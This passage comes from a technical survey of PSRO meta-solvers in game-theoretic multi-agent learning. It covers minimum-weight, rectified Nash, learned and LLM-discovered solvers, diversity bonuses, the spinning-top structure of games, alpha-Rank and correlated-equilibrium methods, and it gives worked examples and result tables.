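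Projected replicator dynamics applies this minimum to replicator dynamics. Whenever an update takes a weight below the minimum, the solver moves to the nearest set of weights in which none is below it. With three policies and g = 0.3, the minimum is 0.1. If an update gives weights of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the solver raises the last to 0.10 and subtracts 0.045 from each of the others, giving 0.555, 0.345 and 0.10.

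Lanctot and colleagues used the same minimum with multiplicative weights and with regret matching. For each policy, regret matching keeps a running total of how much more that policy would have earned than the mixture did. It then weights the policies in proportion to these totals, counting negative totals as zero.

In the four-strategy game, the best response depends on g. When the population is rock and paper, rock gets the minimum weight, g/2, and paper gets the rest, 1 − g/2. If g is below 0.6, the best response is scissors, as under Nash weighting. If g is between 0.6 and 0.8, the best response is the fourth strategy, which is therefore added one round earlier than under Nash weighting. If g is above 0.8, the best response is paper, which is already in the population, so the loop stalls.

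The minimum weight also makes the final mixture exploitable. Once the population has all four strategies, rock, paper and scissors each keep a weight of g/4, and the fourth strategy earns 2/5 against each of them. The mixture's exploitability is therefore 0.3g, or 0.12 when g is 0.4, while the equilibrium's is 0. Using a Nash solver for the final mixture removes this exploitability, but policies at the minimum weight still take up training games. With 20 policies and g = 0.1, each of them appears in 0.5% of training games. If one policy beats all the others, the other 19 take up 9.5%.

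Even then, the learner gains little by learning to beat these policies. Going from always losing to one of them to always beating it raises the learner's average payoff by only 0.01. In the 2017 poker experiments, no single value of g gave both the lowest exploitability and the highest winnings against fixed opponents.

### Training against the opponents an agent beats

Balduzzi and colleagues objected that under Nash weighting, a population stops growing once it contains an equilibrium of the full game, even if it could still learn to win by more against weak opponents.

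They illustrate this with a game in which each agent is a point in a disc. An agent at (v₁, v₂) earns v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against one at (w₁, w₂). Three points at equal angles and equal distances from the centre form a game of rock-paper-scissors. An equal mixture of them ties with every agent in the disc, so no response can gain anything. Moving all three points twice as far from the centre would not make the mixture any safer, but the best of them would win twice as much against any given opponent, so the larger triangle is better at exploiting mistakes.

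As a remedy, Balduzzi and colleagues propose rectified Nash, which first computes the usual equilibrium. For each agent i in the equilibrium's support, it then trains a new agent against only the members of the population that i beats or ties with, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. In the disc, this moves rock, paper and scissors outwards. Training them against the agents they lose to would shrink the triangle, because rock, for example, would become more like scissors to beat paper. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore argue that agents should build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses.

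The method needs a training run for every agent in the support, so a round can take several times as much computation as in ordinary PSRO. If one agent beats all the others, the method trains only against that agent, as Nash weighting does. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that if every agent has its own weakness, the population may fill up with specialists whose tactics work against only one opponent.

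They tested the method on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas. The player who puts more coins in an area wins it, and the player who wins more areas wins the game. Dividing the coins 5, 5, 0 beats 4, 3, 3, which beats 6, 2, 2, which beats 5, 5, 0. In differentiable Lotto, each player spreads one unit of resources over several points on a plane and competes to be close to nine customers. The payoff changes smoothly with the points' positions, so the agents could learn by following its slope.

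Each method had the same number of calls to the oracle, and the researchers compared the resulting populations by relative population performance. Rectified Nash beat Nash weights, equal weights and self-play over a wide range of budgets. Nash weights and equal weights performed about equally well, so calculating an ordinary equilibrium brought little benefit in these experiments. Self-play did worst when only its last agent counted. When all its agents counted, it still did worst in Lotto but slightly outperformed Nash and equal weights in Blotto.

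These comparisons leave out the computation needed to fill the payoff table. They also don't measure exploitability, although Blotto has so few ways to divide the coins (66) that exploitability can be calculated exactly.

### Where rectified Nash stops

In the four-strategy game that McAleer and colleagues built as a counterexample, rectified Nash starts from rock and adds paper and then scissors, just as Nash weighting does. The equilibrium then gives each a weight of 1/3. Rock beats scissors and ties itself, so its successor trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Likewise, paper's successor trains against paper and rock, and scissors' successor trains against scissors and paper. The table shows what each strategy earns against these mixtures.

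| Strategy | Against rock and scissors | Against paper and rock | Against scissors and paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Scissors | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fourth | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The best response to each pair is the agent that the new one was meant to improve on, so no new agent joins the population and the loop stops with an exploitability of 2/5. The fourth strategy is the only one that beats the whole population, but it is second best in every column.

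The example depends on how one reads the rule. Balduzzi and colleagues' pseudocode does not exclude opponents according to the old agent's results. It replaces the new agent's own losses with zeros, so a candidate's score is

Σⱼ pⱼ × max(payoff against j, 0).

By this rule, the fourth strategy scores 2/5 and the others score 1/3 each, so the oracle would find it. But if the fourth strategy won by 3/10 instead of 2/5, it would score less than 1/3 and the oracle would miss it again, so both versions can stop too early.

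McAleer and colleagues also found that rectified Nash rarely came close to equilibrium in random games. They add that Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues had already seen it fail to converge in Kuhn poker, in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019). A likely reason, as in the example, is that an agent that never practises against opponents it loses to has no incentive to fix its weaknesses, which it usually must do to become less exploitable.

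### Stopping before equilibrium

Another option is to let the solver move towards equilibrium but stop it early. Regularised replicator dynamics, which Yongzhao Wang and Michael Wellman proposed, stops once no policy in the population could gain more than a set threshold by replacing the mixture. If the solver starts from equal weights, a high threshold leaves them nearly equal, and a low one brings them close to an equilibrium.

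When the population contains rock and paper, switching from the mixture to pure paper gains an amount equal to rock's weight. With an allowance of 0.35, the solver therefore stops when rock's weight is just below 0.35, and the best response is the fourth strategy. With an allowance of 0.1, the best response is scissors. With an allowance of 0.5 or more, the solver keeps its initial equal weights, and the oracle returns paper again.

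A minimum weight protects all policies equally, whereas replicator dynamics reduces a policy's weight faster the more it loses. Under replicator dynamics, a very weak policy can therefore almost disappear while close rivals of the leader remain.

Wang and Wellman reported that their solver outperformed existing ones in several games. But the allowance still has to come from outside the payoff table. The results between rock and paper don't indicate that 0.35 is better than 0.1. The theorem that any solver using only the table can be very slow also applies here.

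### One population, several scores

Scoring each solver by its own weights can make identical populations look unequal. Suppose several solvers have all produced the same population, rock and paper, in the four-strategy game:

| Method of weighting | Weight on rock | Weight on paper | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium of the population | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum weight with g = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
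| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Least exploitable in the full game | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.4 |

Equal weights look twice as good as Nash weights, although the policies are identical. Once the population contains all four strategies, Nash weights do better, with an exploitability of 0 compared with 0.3 for equal weights.

Wellman and colleagues advise scoring every population with the same solver, which removes this difference, but the scores still depend on which solver is used. A population's Nash mixture can become more exploitable when a useful policy is added. Population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture of the population's policies, never rises when a policy is added. This makes it the better measure of what training has produced, although researchers can only estimate it in a large game. Relative population performance is easier to calculate,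 but it may not rank the populations, because A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Even in a fair comparison, the better solver can change over time. In the earlier tests of Global PSRO on 13-card Goofspiel, equal weights did better than Nash weights at first but worse at the end.

### Learning which solver to use

If the best weights change during training, a program might learn to choose them. Neural Auto-Curricula, which Xidong Feng and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the solver with a neural network that takes the payoff table as input and outputs weights. To train this network, the method runs the PSRO loop on sample games and adjusts the network to make the final population less exploitable.

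Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Self-adaptive PSRO*, keep the existing solvers and learn how to combine them. Each round, their program chooses:

- how much to rely on equal weights, projected replicator dynamics and alpha-Rank, a solver based on a random walk between strategies;
- how far the new policy should start from the previous one rather than from a random network;
- how long to train the new policy.

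The final weights are an average of the three solvers' answers. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the rounds so far and predicts the next settings. It learned from records of earlier runs in which Optuna, a standard tool for tuning software, chose the settings. Each record lists the settings for every round and a score that adds NashConv to training time, both relative to the first round.

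The researchers trained one Transformer on random games with 200 strategies per player and another on Leduc poker, then used them in other games without retraining. In all five sizes of random game, the Transformer finished with a lower NashConv than any of the three solvers alone. It did so in only two of the five sequential games, Negotiation and tic-tac-toe.

Optuna also beat the single solvers in the random games. In the sequential games, its results improved quickly and then stalled. In Leduc poker and Goofspiel, it cut training drastically after about ten rounds, probably because the time term had come to dominate the score. The new policies were then too weak to reduce NashConv further.

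It is less clear that the Transformer learned when to switch solvers. Li, Li and colleagues show the weights for one random game, in which the Transformer gave each solver about a third of the weight throughout the run. A fixed average of the three might therefore have done nearly as well.

The researchers also scored each method by its own weights, as they acknowledge. Equal weights did well early and then levelled off at a high NashConv. Part of that plateau may come from the scoring, since equal weights keep the first random policies in the final mixture even when the population contains a much better policy. The study used projected replicator dynamics instead of an exact Nash solver, so it does not show how the Transformer compares with exact Nash weighting.

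### A solver written by a language model

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for a solver written as ordinary code, partly because neural networks make solvers hard to interpret. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of programs and repeatedly asks a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve one of them. AlphaEvolve tested each new program on a set of games and favoured programs with low exploitability when choosing which to modify next.

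The search started from equal weights and could separately change the solver that chose training opponents and the solver that weighted the final population. It used four training games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used exact payoffs and exact best responses.

The resulting method is called SHOR-PSRO, short for smoothed hybrid optimistic regret. Its training solver starts from equal weights and repeats these steps at least 1,000 times:

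1. Calculate what each policy earns against the current mixture, and subtract the average over all policies.
2. Extrapolate the latest change by taking 1.5 times the current result minus 0.5 times the previous one.
3. Add a small bonus for policies with low weight, rescale the results, and add them to each policy's running total. Reset negative totals to zero.
4. Make one set of weights proportional to the totals, and another proportional to exp(payoff/T), which favours the policies that currently earn the most.
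5. Blend the two sets.

The solver returns the average of the blended weights over all steps. During the first 75 rounds of PSRO, the share of the second set falls from 30% to 5%, the bonus falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and T falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A lower T concentrates the second set on the best policies. At T = 0.5, a lead of 0.05 in payoff raises a policy's weight by about 10%, while at T = 0.01 it multiplies the weight by almost 150. The solver for the final population takes at least 8,000 steps, gives the second set a 1% share, and returns the last weights instead of the average.

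SHOR-PSRO matched or beat the best standard solver in eight of 11 test games. These games included larger versions of the training games, such as four-player Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice with six-sided dice. The standard solvers included equal weights, projected replicator dynamics and, in two-player games, exact Nash weights. Li, Schultz and colleagues plot each method's exploitability but do not state by how much SHOR-PSRO beat Nash or equal weights.

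In random games with three to five players, it reached lower exploitability than equal weights, projected replicator dynamics, regret matching and alpha-Rank. The researchers left out two-player random games because a linear programme solves them exactly.

Most of the solver's complexity turned out to be unnecessary. The table shows the results of changing one part at a time. Scores measure improvement over the full method on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the middle half of the games, so a negative score means the change made results worse.

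| Change | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Use only the second set of weights | −1.525 |
| Train with the solver for the final population | −0.557 |
| Remove the extrapolation | −0.017 |
| Remove the bonus | +0.007 |
| Use only the first set of weights | +0.012 |
| Keep the settings fixed throughout | +0.013 |
| Use the training solver for both jobs | +0.048 |

The method needed the running totals but not its distinctive blend and schedule. Separate solvers for training and evaluation did not help either. A much simpler version, without the extrapolation, the bonus or the blend, scored 0.032 better overall. It was slightly worse on the four training games and better on the others, which suggests that some of the extra parts were fitted to the games used in the search.

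The published code compares each policy with the plain average of all policies, rather than with the current mixture as ordinary regret matching does. As a result, if the population contains weak policies, the weights may never reach an equilibrium, however many steps the solver takes.

Suppose a program that loses every game joins the three Go programs from earlier. The equilibrium is unchanged, with 0.625 on the value-network version, 0.25 on Zen and 0.125 on the policy-network version. But the newcomer lowers the average, so the totals of the other three keep growing. The simplified solver settles on weights proportional to each program's lead over the average. In the same order, these leads are about 0.39, 0.10 and 0.22, which give weights of 0.55, 0.14 and 0.31. Playing the value-network version instead of this mixture would gain about 0.09. Like regularised replicator dynamics, the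 solver stops short of equilibrium, though nobody designed it to do so.

It is hard to tell how much of SHOR-PSRO's advantage comes from better populations. Li, Schultz and colleagues treat the training solver and the final weighting as parts of one method, and they describe standard PSRO as using the same solver for both. Equal weights are therefore at the same disadvantage as in *Self-adaptive PSRO*. The experiments also use exact best responses, so it is unclear whether the results would hold with learned policies.

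AlphaEvolve gave each candidate solver access to the payoff table, the game itself and a function that calculates best responses. With the game and the function, a solver could have tested possible opponents as Global PSRO does. The winning code uses only the table, so it remains subject to the same worst cases as the solvers people designed.

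## Training for a more varied population

Several methods give the new policy a bonus reward for differing from the rest of the population, instead of changing the weights on opponents. Researchers want variety because a varied population can exploit more kinds of weak opponent and may reach an equilibrium of the full game sooner.

### Holding an equilibrium without knowing the game

In the disc game from the previous section, a large triangle of rock, paper and scissors has the same equilibrium as a small one but wins more against a bad opponent. Suppose a winning move earns 0.1 when both players come from a weak population near the centre, and 1 when both come from a strong population further out. Against an opponent who always plays the strong rock, the strong paper earns 1 and the weak paper only 0.32.

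Balduzzi and colleagues also imagine adding a move that always forces a tie. If double oracle starts with that move, it stops in the first round with an exploitability of 0, and the population cannot beat anyone. This is good enough for a player who only wants to avoid losing, but a poor result for one who expects to meet opponents who make mistakes.

### Gamescapes and effective diversity

Each row of the payoff table lists one policy's results against every member of the population. A mixture's results are a weighted average of the rows. Balduzzi and colleagues use the term "empirical gamescape" for the set of all results that mixtures can produce.

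For rock, paper and scissors, the gamescape is a triangle with corners (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). An equilibrium is a point with no negative entries, and the only one here is the centre, (0, 0, 0). Adding a second copy of scissors makes the rows longer, but the gamescape is still a triangle. A transitive game gives a line segment, because the policies differ only in rating. Longer cycles need more dimensions. A cycle of seven policies, in which each beats only the next, gives a six-dimensional gamescape.

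Balduzzi and colleagues also define effective diversity, which counts only wins between policies in the equilibrium:

d = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0),

where p is the maximum-entropy equilibrium and A is the payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine possible pairings are wins for the first player, and each pairing has probability 1/9, so d is 1/3. For the weak population in the disc game, it is 1/30. Rectified Nash trains new policies to increase this quantity.

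A population can improve even as its effective diversity falls. In the four-strategy game, adding the fourth strategy to rock, paper and scissors moves all the weight to the fourth. This lowers effective diversity from 1/3 to 0, but it also lowers exploitability from 2/5 to 0.

### Bonuses for new results

Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, count every policy, whether or not it is in the equilibrium. They use a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that physicists developed to describe particles that repel each other. Here the items are policies, and two policies with similar rows rarely appear in the same subset. The diversity of the population is the expected size of the subset,

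Tr(I − (AAᵀ + I)⁻¹),

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The oracle then maximises

payoff against the opponents' mixture + τ × diversity of the enlarged population,

where τ sets the strength of the bonus.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, use two bonuses. Response diversity is the squared distance from the new policy's row of results to the nearest point of the gamescape, so it is 0 for any policy whose results a mixture can already reproduce. Behavioural diversity compares how often the new policy and the current mixture reach each situation and take each action there. The oracle maximises

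payoff + λ₁ × behavioural diversity + λ₂ × response diversity.

Calculating behavioural diversity exactly is impractical in a large game. Liu and colleagues therefore train a network, on the situations and actions that the current mixture produces, to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The trained network predicts poorly on unfamiliar combinations of situation and action, so its prediction error serves as the bonus.

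The table shows how the measures based on results respond to different additions to rock, paper and scissors.

| Addition | Effective diversity | Expected subset size | Response diversity of the addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 1.50 | – |
| Copy of scissors | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Fourth strategy | 0 | 2.15 | 0.48 |
| Policy that loses to all three by 2/5 | 0.33 | 2.15 | 0.48 |

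The expected subset size rises slightly even for an exact copy. More seriously, both it and response diversity give the fourth strategy the same score as its opposite, which always loses. Only the payoff term favours the fourth strategy over its opposite, and a large bonus can outweigh that term. A policy that resigns at once and loses to all three by 1 has a response diversity of 3. If λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is above 0.56, the oracle selects this policy over the fourth strategy.

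Liu and colleagues found that response diversity could push a badly initialised policy towards worse rewards, so they first train on payoff and behavioural diversity, then add response diversity.

### Early results

Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their bonus on payoff tables from 28 games, treating each table as a full game and training no new networks. One table held results for 888 policies from AlphaStar's training. On that table, their method reached the lowest exploitability with fewer than 50 policies, and on the others it did at least as well as the existing PSRO methods. Liu and colleagues left the method out of their test on a football simulator because it relied on evolutionary search, which was too slow for a game of that size.

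The evidence for Liu and colleagues' bonuses is mixed. They added the bonuses to Pipeline PSRO and tested the combination on a game with separate regions to cover, like the one used to test Efficient PSRO.

| Method | Exploitability of the final mixture |
| --- | --- |
| PSRO | 0.547 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.132 |
| With response diversity | 0.138 |
| With behavioural diversity | 0.411 |
| With both | 0.133 |

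Nearly all the improvement over PSRO came from Pipeline PSRO itself. Liu and colleagues argue that this score measures only one mixture, not the whole population. They also used their strongest trained opponent to estimate population exploitability, which was 0.122 with both bonuses and 0.125 with neither, a small but consistent difference.

In the 11-a-side football simulator, agents trained with the combined bonuses had the best goal difference against the built-in teams and won about 60% of games against agents trained with the other methods. Exploitability was too hard to estimate in that game.

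### A larger gamescape need not help

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that bonuses based on results wrongly target the gamescape, which depends on which opponents are already in the population, whereas exploitability depends on every possible opponent.

In their example, the opponent can play rock, paper or scissors. The first player can also play an improved version of each move, which beats the ordinary version. The first player's population contains scissors, improved rock and improved paper, while the opponent's contains only rock, paper and an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the first player's payoffs, including those of two candidates for the next addition.

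| | Rock | Paper | Scissors (not yet found) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Improved rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Improved paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: improved scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half improved rock | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

Improved scissors gets the same results as scissors against the opponent's current policies, so adding it does not enlarge the gamescape. The half-and-half candidate gets new results and enlarges the gamescape, but it is useless because improved rock does at least as well against every move.

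Before either addition, the first player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/5 in the full game by playing scissors and improved rock with probability 2/5 each and improved paper with probability 1/5. Adding improved scissors raises this to 1/3, while adding the half-and-half policy leaves it at 1/5. A bonus for enlarging the gamescape would therefore favor the wrong candidate. The example proves that this can happen, but not how often it happens in training.

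### Policy space diversity

Yao and colleagues' own method, PSD-PSRO, compares what policies do instead of their results. The oracle maximises

payoff + λ × distance to the nearest mixture of the population.

To measure the distance, the program runs the new policy against the opponents' mixture. In each situation the new policy reaches, the program compares that policy's action probabilities with those of a mixture of the existing policies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The distance is the average divergence over these situations, for the mixture of existing policies that makes this average smallest. Finding that mixture exactly is slow, so the program samples some mixtures and uses the closest.

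In the example, improved scissors now gets a bonus because no existing policy plays it. Ordinary rock would get one too, although it is as useless as the half-and-half policy. Enlarging the set of available mixtures can never raise population exploitability, but it may not lower it, even when the added policy is an ordinary best response. In the four-strategy game, adding scissors to rock and paper leaves population exploitability at 2/5. Yao and colleagues' statement that each addition reduces it until it reaches 0 is therefore too strong.

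They also prove that if the loop can no longer enlarge the set of mixtures, the population contains an equilibrium of the full game. Without one, some best response outside the set would earn more than any mixture inside it and also get a bonus, so the oracle would choose something new. The proof gives no limit on the number of rounds. The bonus can also keep the population growing after it has found an equilibrium, which partly answers Balduzzi and colleagues' objection.

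The best evidence for the bonus comes from tests that changed only λ. In a game with seven regions to cover, exploitability fell from 0.409 with no bonus to 0.017 at λ = 2, then rose to 0.082 at λ = 50. In Leduc poker, it fell from 0.590 with no bonus to 0.356 at λ = 0.5, but was 0.664 at λ = 5, worse than with no bonus. Yao and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ in advance.

In eight-card Goofspiel, PSD-PSRO won 57.8% of games against PSRO, 63.0% against Pipeline PSRO and 64.2% against rectified Nash. Calculating the bonus took 7.9% of the running time in Leduc poker. Yao and colleagues could not compare their bonus with the two from 2021 in these card games, because one did not scale and the code for the other was unavailable.

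The benefit of variety still seems to depend on the game. A method that rewards varied behaviour beat Anytime PSRO in the 2026 tests of Simulation-Free PSRO on Leduc poker, but not on two-player Goofspiel. Global PSRO doesn't need a definition of variety because it chooses the response with the lowest estimated population exploitability.

### How much variety a game needs

In the spinning-top account of games, cycles are most common at intermediate skill and rare near the top. If this is right, a population needs many policies to improve past intermediate skill and fewer after that.

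Czarnecki and colleagues use Nash clustering to measure the width of the top. They find the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the payoff table, take the policies in its support as the first cluster, remove them and repeat. If the four-strategy game also includes a policy that loses to all the others, the first cluster is the fourth strategy, the second is rock, paper and scissors, and the third is the losing policy, so the cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 form a small spinning top.

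They then prove a result about population size for an idealised game made of layers, where every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. The population has a fixed size, and each step replaces one member with a policy that beats all the current members. The newcomer can't come from below the highest layer reached so far, because a member of that layer would beat it. It may come from the same layer, but once the population holds that whole layer, the next newcomer must come from a higher one.

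A population as large as the widest layer is therefore always enough, and one that starts above that layer can be smaller. In the four-strategy game, a population of one can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. The theorem guarantees that a population of three will succeed, but two are enough if they are rock and paper, because only the fourth strategy beats both.

According to Czarnecki and colleagues, this explains why programs that begin by imitating people or by searching ahead need less elaborate training against varied opponents, because they start in a higher layer. It does not give a population size in advance, because finding the widest layer means going through the whole game tree.

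### Evidence for the spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues tested small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, two forms of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and AlphaStar's StarCraft policies. For the board games, they built about 1,000 agents per game from search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. All nine payoff tables had the expected shape.

They also ran a training simulation on each table. It started with a population of the weakest policies and repeatedly replaced the oldest policy in the population with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same policies, but populations above a critical size reached the strongest policies in almost every game.

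The choice of agents could explain part of the shape. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ policies that behave differently, so a sample of 1,000 is tiny. Agents that search deeply also rely less on random moves and tend to play alike, which would narrow the top. For StarCraft, Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape reflects how AlphaStar was trained. Its earliest policies look as if they were trying to lose because later ones trained to beat them.

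*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* uses records of human games instead of artificial agents and treats each range of Elo ratings as one strategy. Clusters were largest between about 1300 and 1700, and a population of 50 was enough for the training simulation to converge. But a rating range averages over many people with different styles. Where two ranges had no games between them, the researchers used Elo's prediction, which cannot produce a cycle. Such gaps are probably most common at extreme ratings, where few people play, and would make the clusters there look smaller.

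*JiangJun* (2023), which describes a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), reports the same shape. Clusters were largest at middling ratings, and cycles of three were most common among policies that won 40% to 60% of their matches. The cycle counts are weak evidence, because a policy that beats w others and loses to l can belong to at most w × l cycles of three. With 100 opponents, that limit is 2,500 for a policy that wins half its matches and 900 for one that wins 90%, so even random results would tend to produce a peak in the middle. The cluster sizes are better evidence because they have no such built-in limit.

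Some games do not have this shape. In the disc game, no population size stopped the training simulation from cycling. In Colonel Blotto, clusters kept growing as skill increased, because a strong player has to be equally unpredictable about which areas get the most coins. Kuhn poker looked similar. In games like these, variety matters most among the strongest policies.

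## More than two players and partly shared interests

The guarantees for equilibrium weights in earlier sections mostly assume two players with opposite interests. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, regardless of the number of players. But with a third player, or with two players who can both gain, an equilibrium strategy may not protect the player who follows it.

### Two conventions

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-player vote that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone earns 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority earn 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1.

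Suppose two research groups run double oracle on this game. The first group starts with a policy that always chooses 0. When both opponents choose 0, the best response is also 0, so the loop stops at once with an exploitability of 0. The second group starts with a policy that always chooses 1, and its loop stops just as quickly. If an agent from the first population plays two agents from the second, it loses 1 every time. This is an extreme case of the loss that joint-policy correlation measured in laser tag.

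Mixing the two choices does not remove the risk. A player who chooses 0 with probability p loses p on average if both opponents choose 1, and 1 − p if both choose 0, so the best guarantee is −1/2. But if the opponents had to announce independent strategies first, the player could always earn at least 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two corresponding values are equal by the minimax theorem.

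The payoffs in this vote always sum to zero, so the third player causes the trouble. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that adding a player amounts to dropping the zero-sum condition. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a third player, who has no moves, receives whatever makes the payoffs sum to zero. The earlier choice between theatre and football, for example, becomes zero-sum when such a player is added.

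Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. With three players, a policy's expected payoff contains products of the opponents' unknown weights, so the conditions for an equilibrium are no longer linear. No known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every such game in polynomial time, and researchers doubt that one exists. Muller and colleagues note that even approximate equilibria are intractable in some two-player games.

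The payoff table also grows quickly. If each of n players has K policies, it has Kⁿ cells, each with one payoff per player.

| Players | Cells with 20 policies each | New cells when each player adds one policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 400 | 41 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,261 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 34,481 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 884,101 |

At 400 games per cell, the five-player table takes 1.28 billion games. Symmetry greatly reduces this number because it doesn't matter which player uses which policy. Five players with the same 20 policies can form only 42,504 different combinations.

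### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank, introduced in 2019, weights each profile (an assignment of one policy to each player) by the long-run share of time a random walk spends there, so it doesn't need to find an equilibrium or choose between several. At each step of the walk, a player and an alternative policy for that player are drawn at random. The walk is likely to make the switch if it would raise that player's payoff, and almost never makes it otherwise. As the probability of unprofitable switches approaches zero, all the weight falls on sink components, which are groups of profiles that the walk can enter but not leave through profitable switches.

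These weights are unique, and solving a system of linear equations gives them. In the vote, each convention gets half the weight. That settles which weights to use in training, but a player can't use them to predict which convention a group of strangers will follow.

Muller and colleagues used alpha-Rank as a meta-solver in PSRO and found that it can fail with ordinary best responses, even in a symmetric zero-sum game. In such a game, alpha-Rank's walk can move from each single policy to those that beat it. The table below shows their example with specific numbers filled in.

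| | A | B | C | D | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everything, so it should end up with all the weight. If the population starts with C, the best response is D, which then gets all the weight. The best response to D is A, and the best response to A is B. With all four in the population, the walk gives weights of 0.3 to A, 0.4 to B, 0.2 to C and 0.1 to D. (Muller and colleagues print 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which are not stationary under the walk, but the outcome is the same.) Against this mixture, C earns 38.7 because it beats B by a large margin, while X earns 0.1. The oracle returns C, which is already in the population, so the loop stops without finding X.

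With Nash weights, the search for a best response would have found X. At an equilibrium of A, B, C and D, none of the four earns more than 0, so X is the best response because it earns 0.1. Alpha-Rank's weights are not an equilibrium, so an existing policy can still gain against them, and a new policy that gains less will then be missed.

Muller and colleagues fix this by changing the oracle to seek a preference-based response, which maximises the total weight of the policies it beats, regardless of margin. A scores 0.3, B and C score 0.4 each, D scores 0.2, and X scores 1. With more players, a policy's score is the total weight of the profiles in which its player would gain by switching to it, and the oracle looks for a separate response for each sink component.

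With this oracle, the loop always finds at least part of the sink component in symmetric two-player games. With more players, it can still stop too early, because reaching the sink may require a policy that looks worse than one the player already has. Requiring the oracle to return only new policies with a positive score fixes this, so the population ends up with at least one complete sink component. The new objective is harder to train for because ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average payoff, which matches the preference score only in special cases, such as two-player symmetric games where one policy always beats the other and every win counts the same.

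In random games with four and five players, the preference-based response found more of the sink components than ordinary best responses did. The poker experiments used ordinary best responses, so they test only the weights. In Kuhn poker with three to five players, alpha-Rank and projected replicator dynamics lowered NashConv at similar rates. In three-player Leduc poker, alpha-Rank lowered it fastest, and equal weights kept it lower than projected replicator dynamics did for much of the run. Muller and colleagues left out exact Nash weights because these were too hard to compute.

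### Joint PSRO and a mediator

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, still use an equilibrium but add a mediator. The mediator draws a policy for each player from a joint distribution that everyone knows, then privately recommends it to that player. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium, which deviation ratings also use, requires only that no player gains by deciding to disobey before hearing it.

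Two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who goes alone earns 1, a driver who waits earns 0, and if they crash, each loses 10. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11. Both wait 83% of the time, they occasionally crash, and each earns 0 on average. A traffic light that lets one driver through at random gives each an average of 1/2, and neither gains by ignoring it.

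The mediator also makes the mathematics easier. Let σ(a, o) be the probability that a player is told to use policy a while the others are told to use the combination o, and let G be the player's payoff. A correlated equilibrium requires, for every player and every pair of policies a and b,

Σₒ σ(a, o) × [G(b, o) − G(a, o)] ≤ 0.

These conditions are linear in σ, so any average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which makes the set of them convex. The traffic light, for example, is the average of "first driver goes" and "second driver goes". In a Nash equilibrium, σ must also be the product of independent probabilities for each player. An average of two such products may not be one itself, so the set of Nash equilibria need not be convex.

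Linear programming can therefore find a correlated equilibrium. To single one out, Marris and colleagues maximise 1 − Σσ². This spreads the probability as evenly as the conditions allow and has exactly one solution, which may not be good for the players. At the junction, both drivers wait 31% of the time and crash 3% of the time, and each still earns 0. A stricter version, which maximises the payoff a player loses by disobeying, selects the traffic light.

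Joint PSRO uses such a distribution as its meta-strategy. In the coarse version, each player trains one response against the other players' joint distribution, so opponents who coordinate in the meta-game also coordinate during training. In the correlated version, a player trains a separate response for every recommendation it might receive, which can double the population each round.

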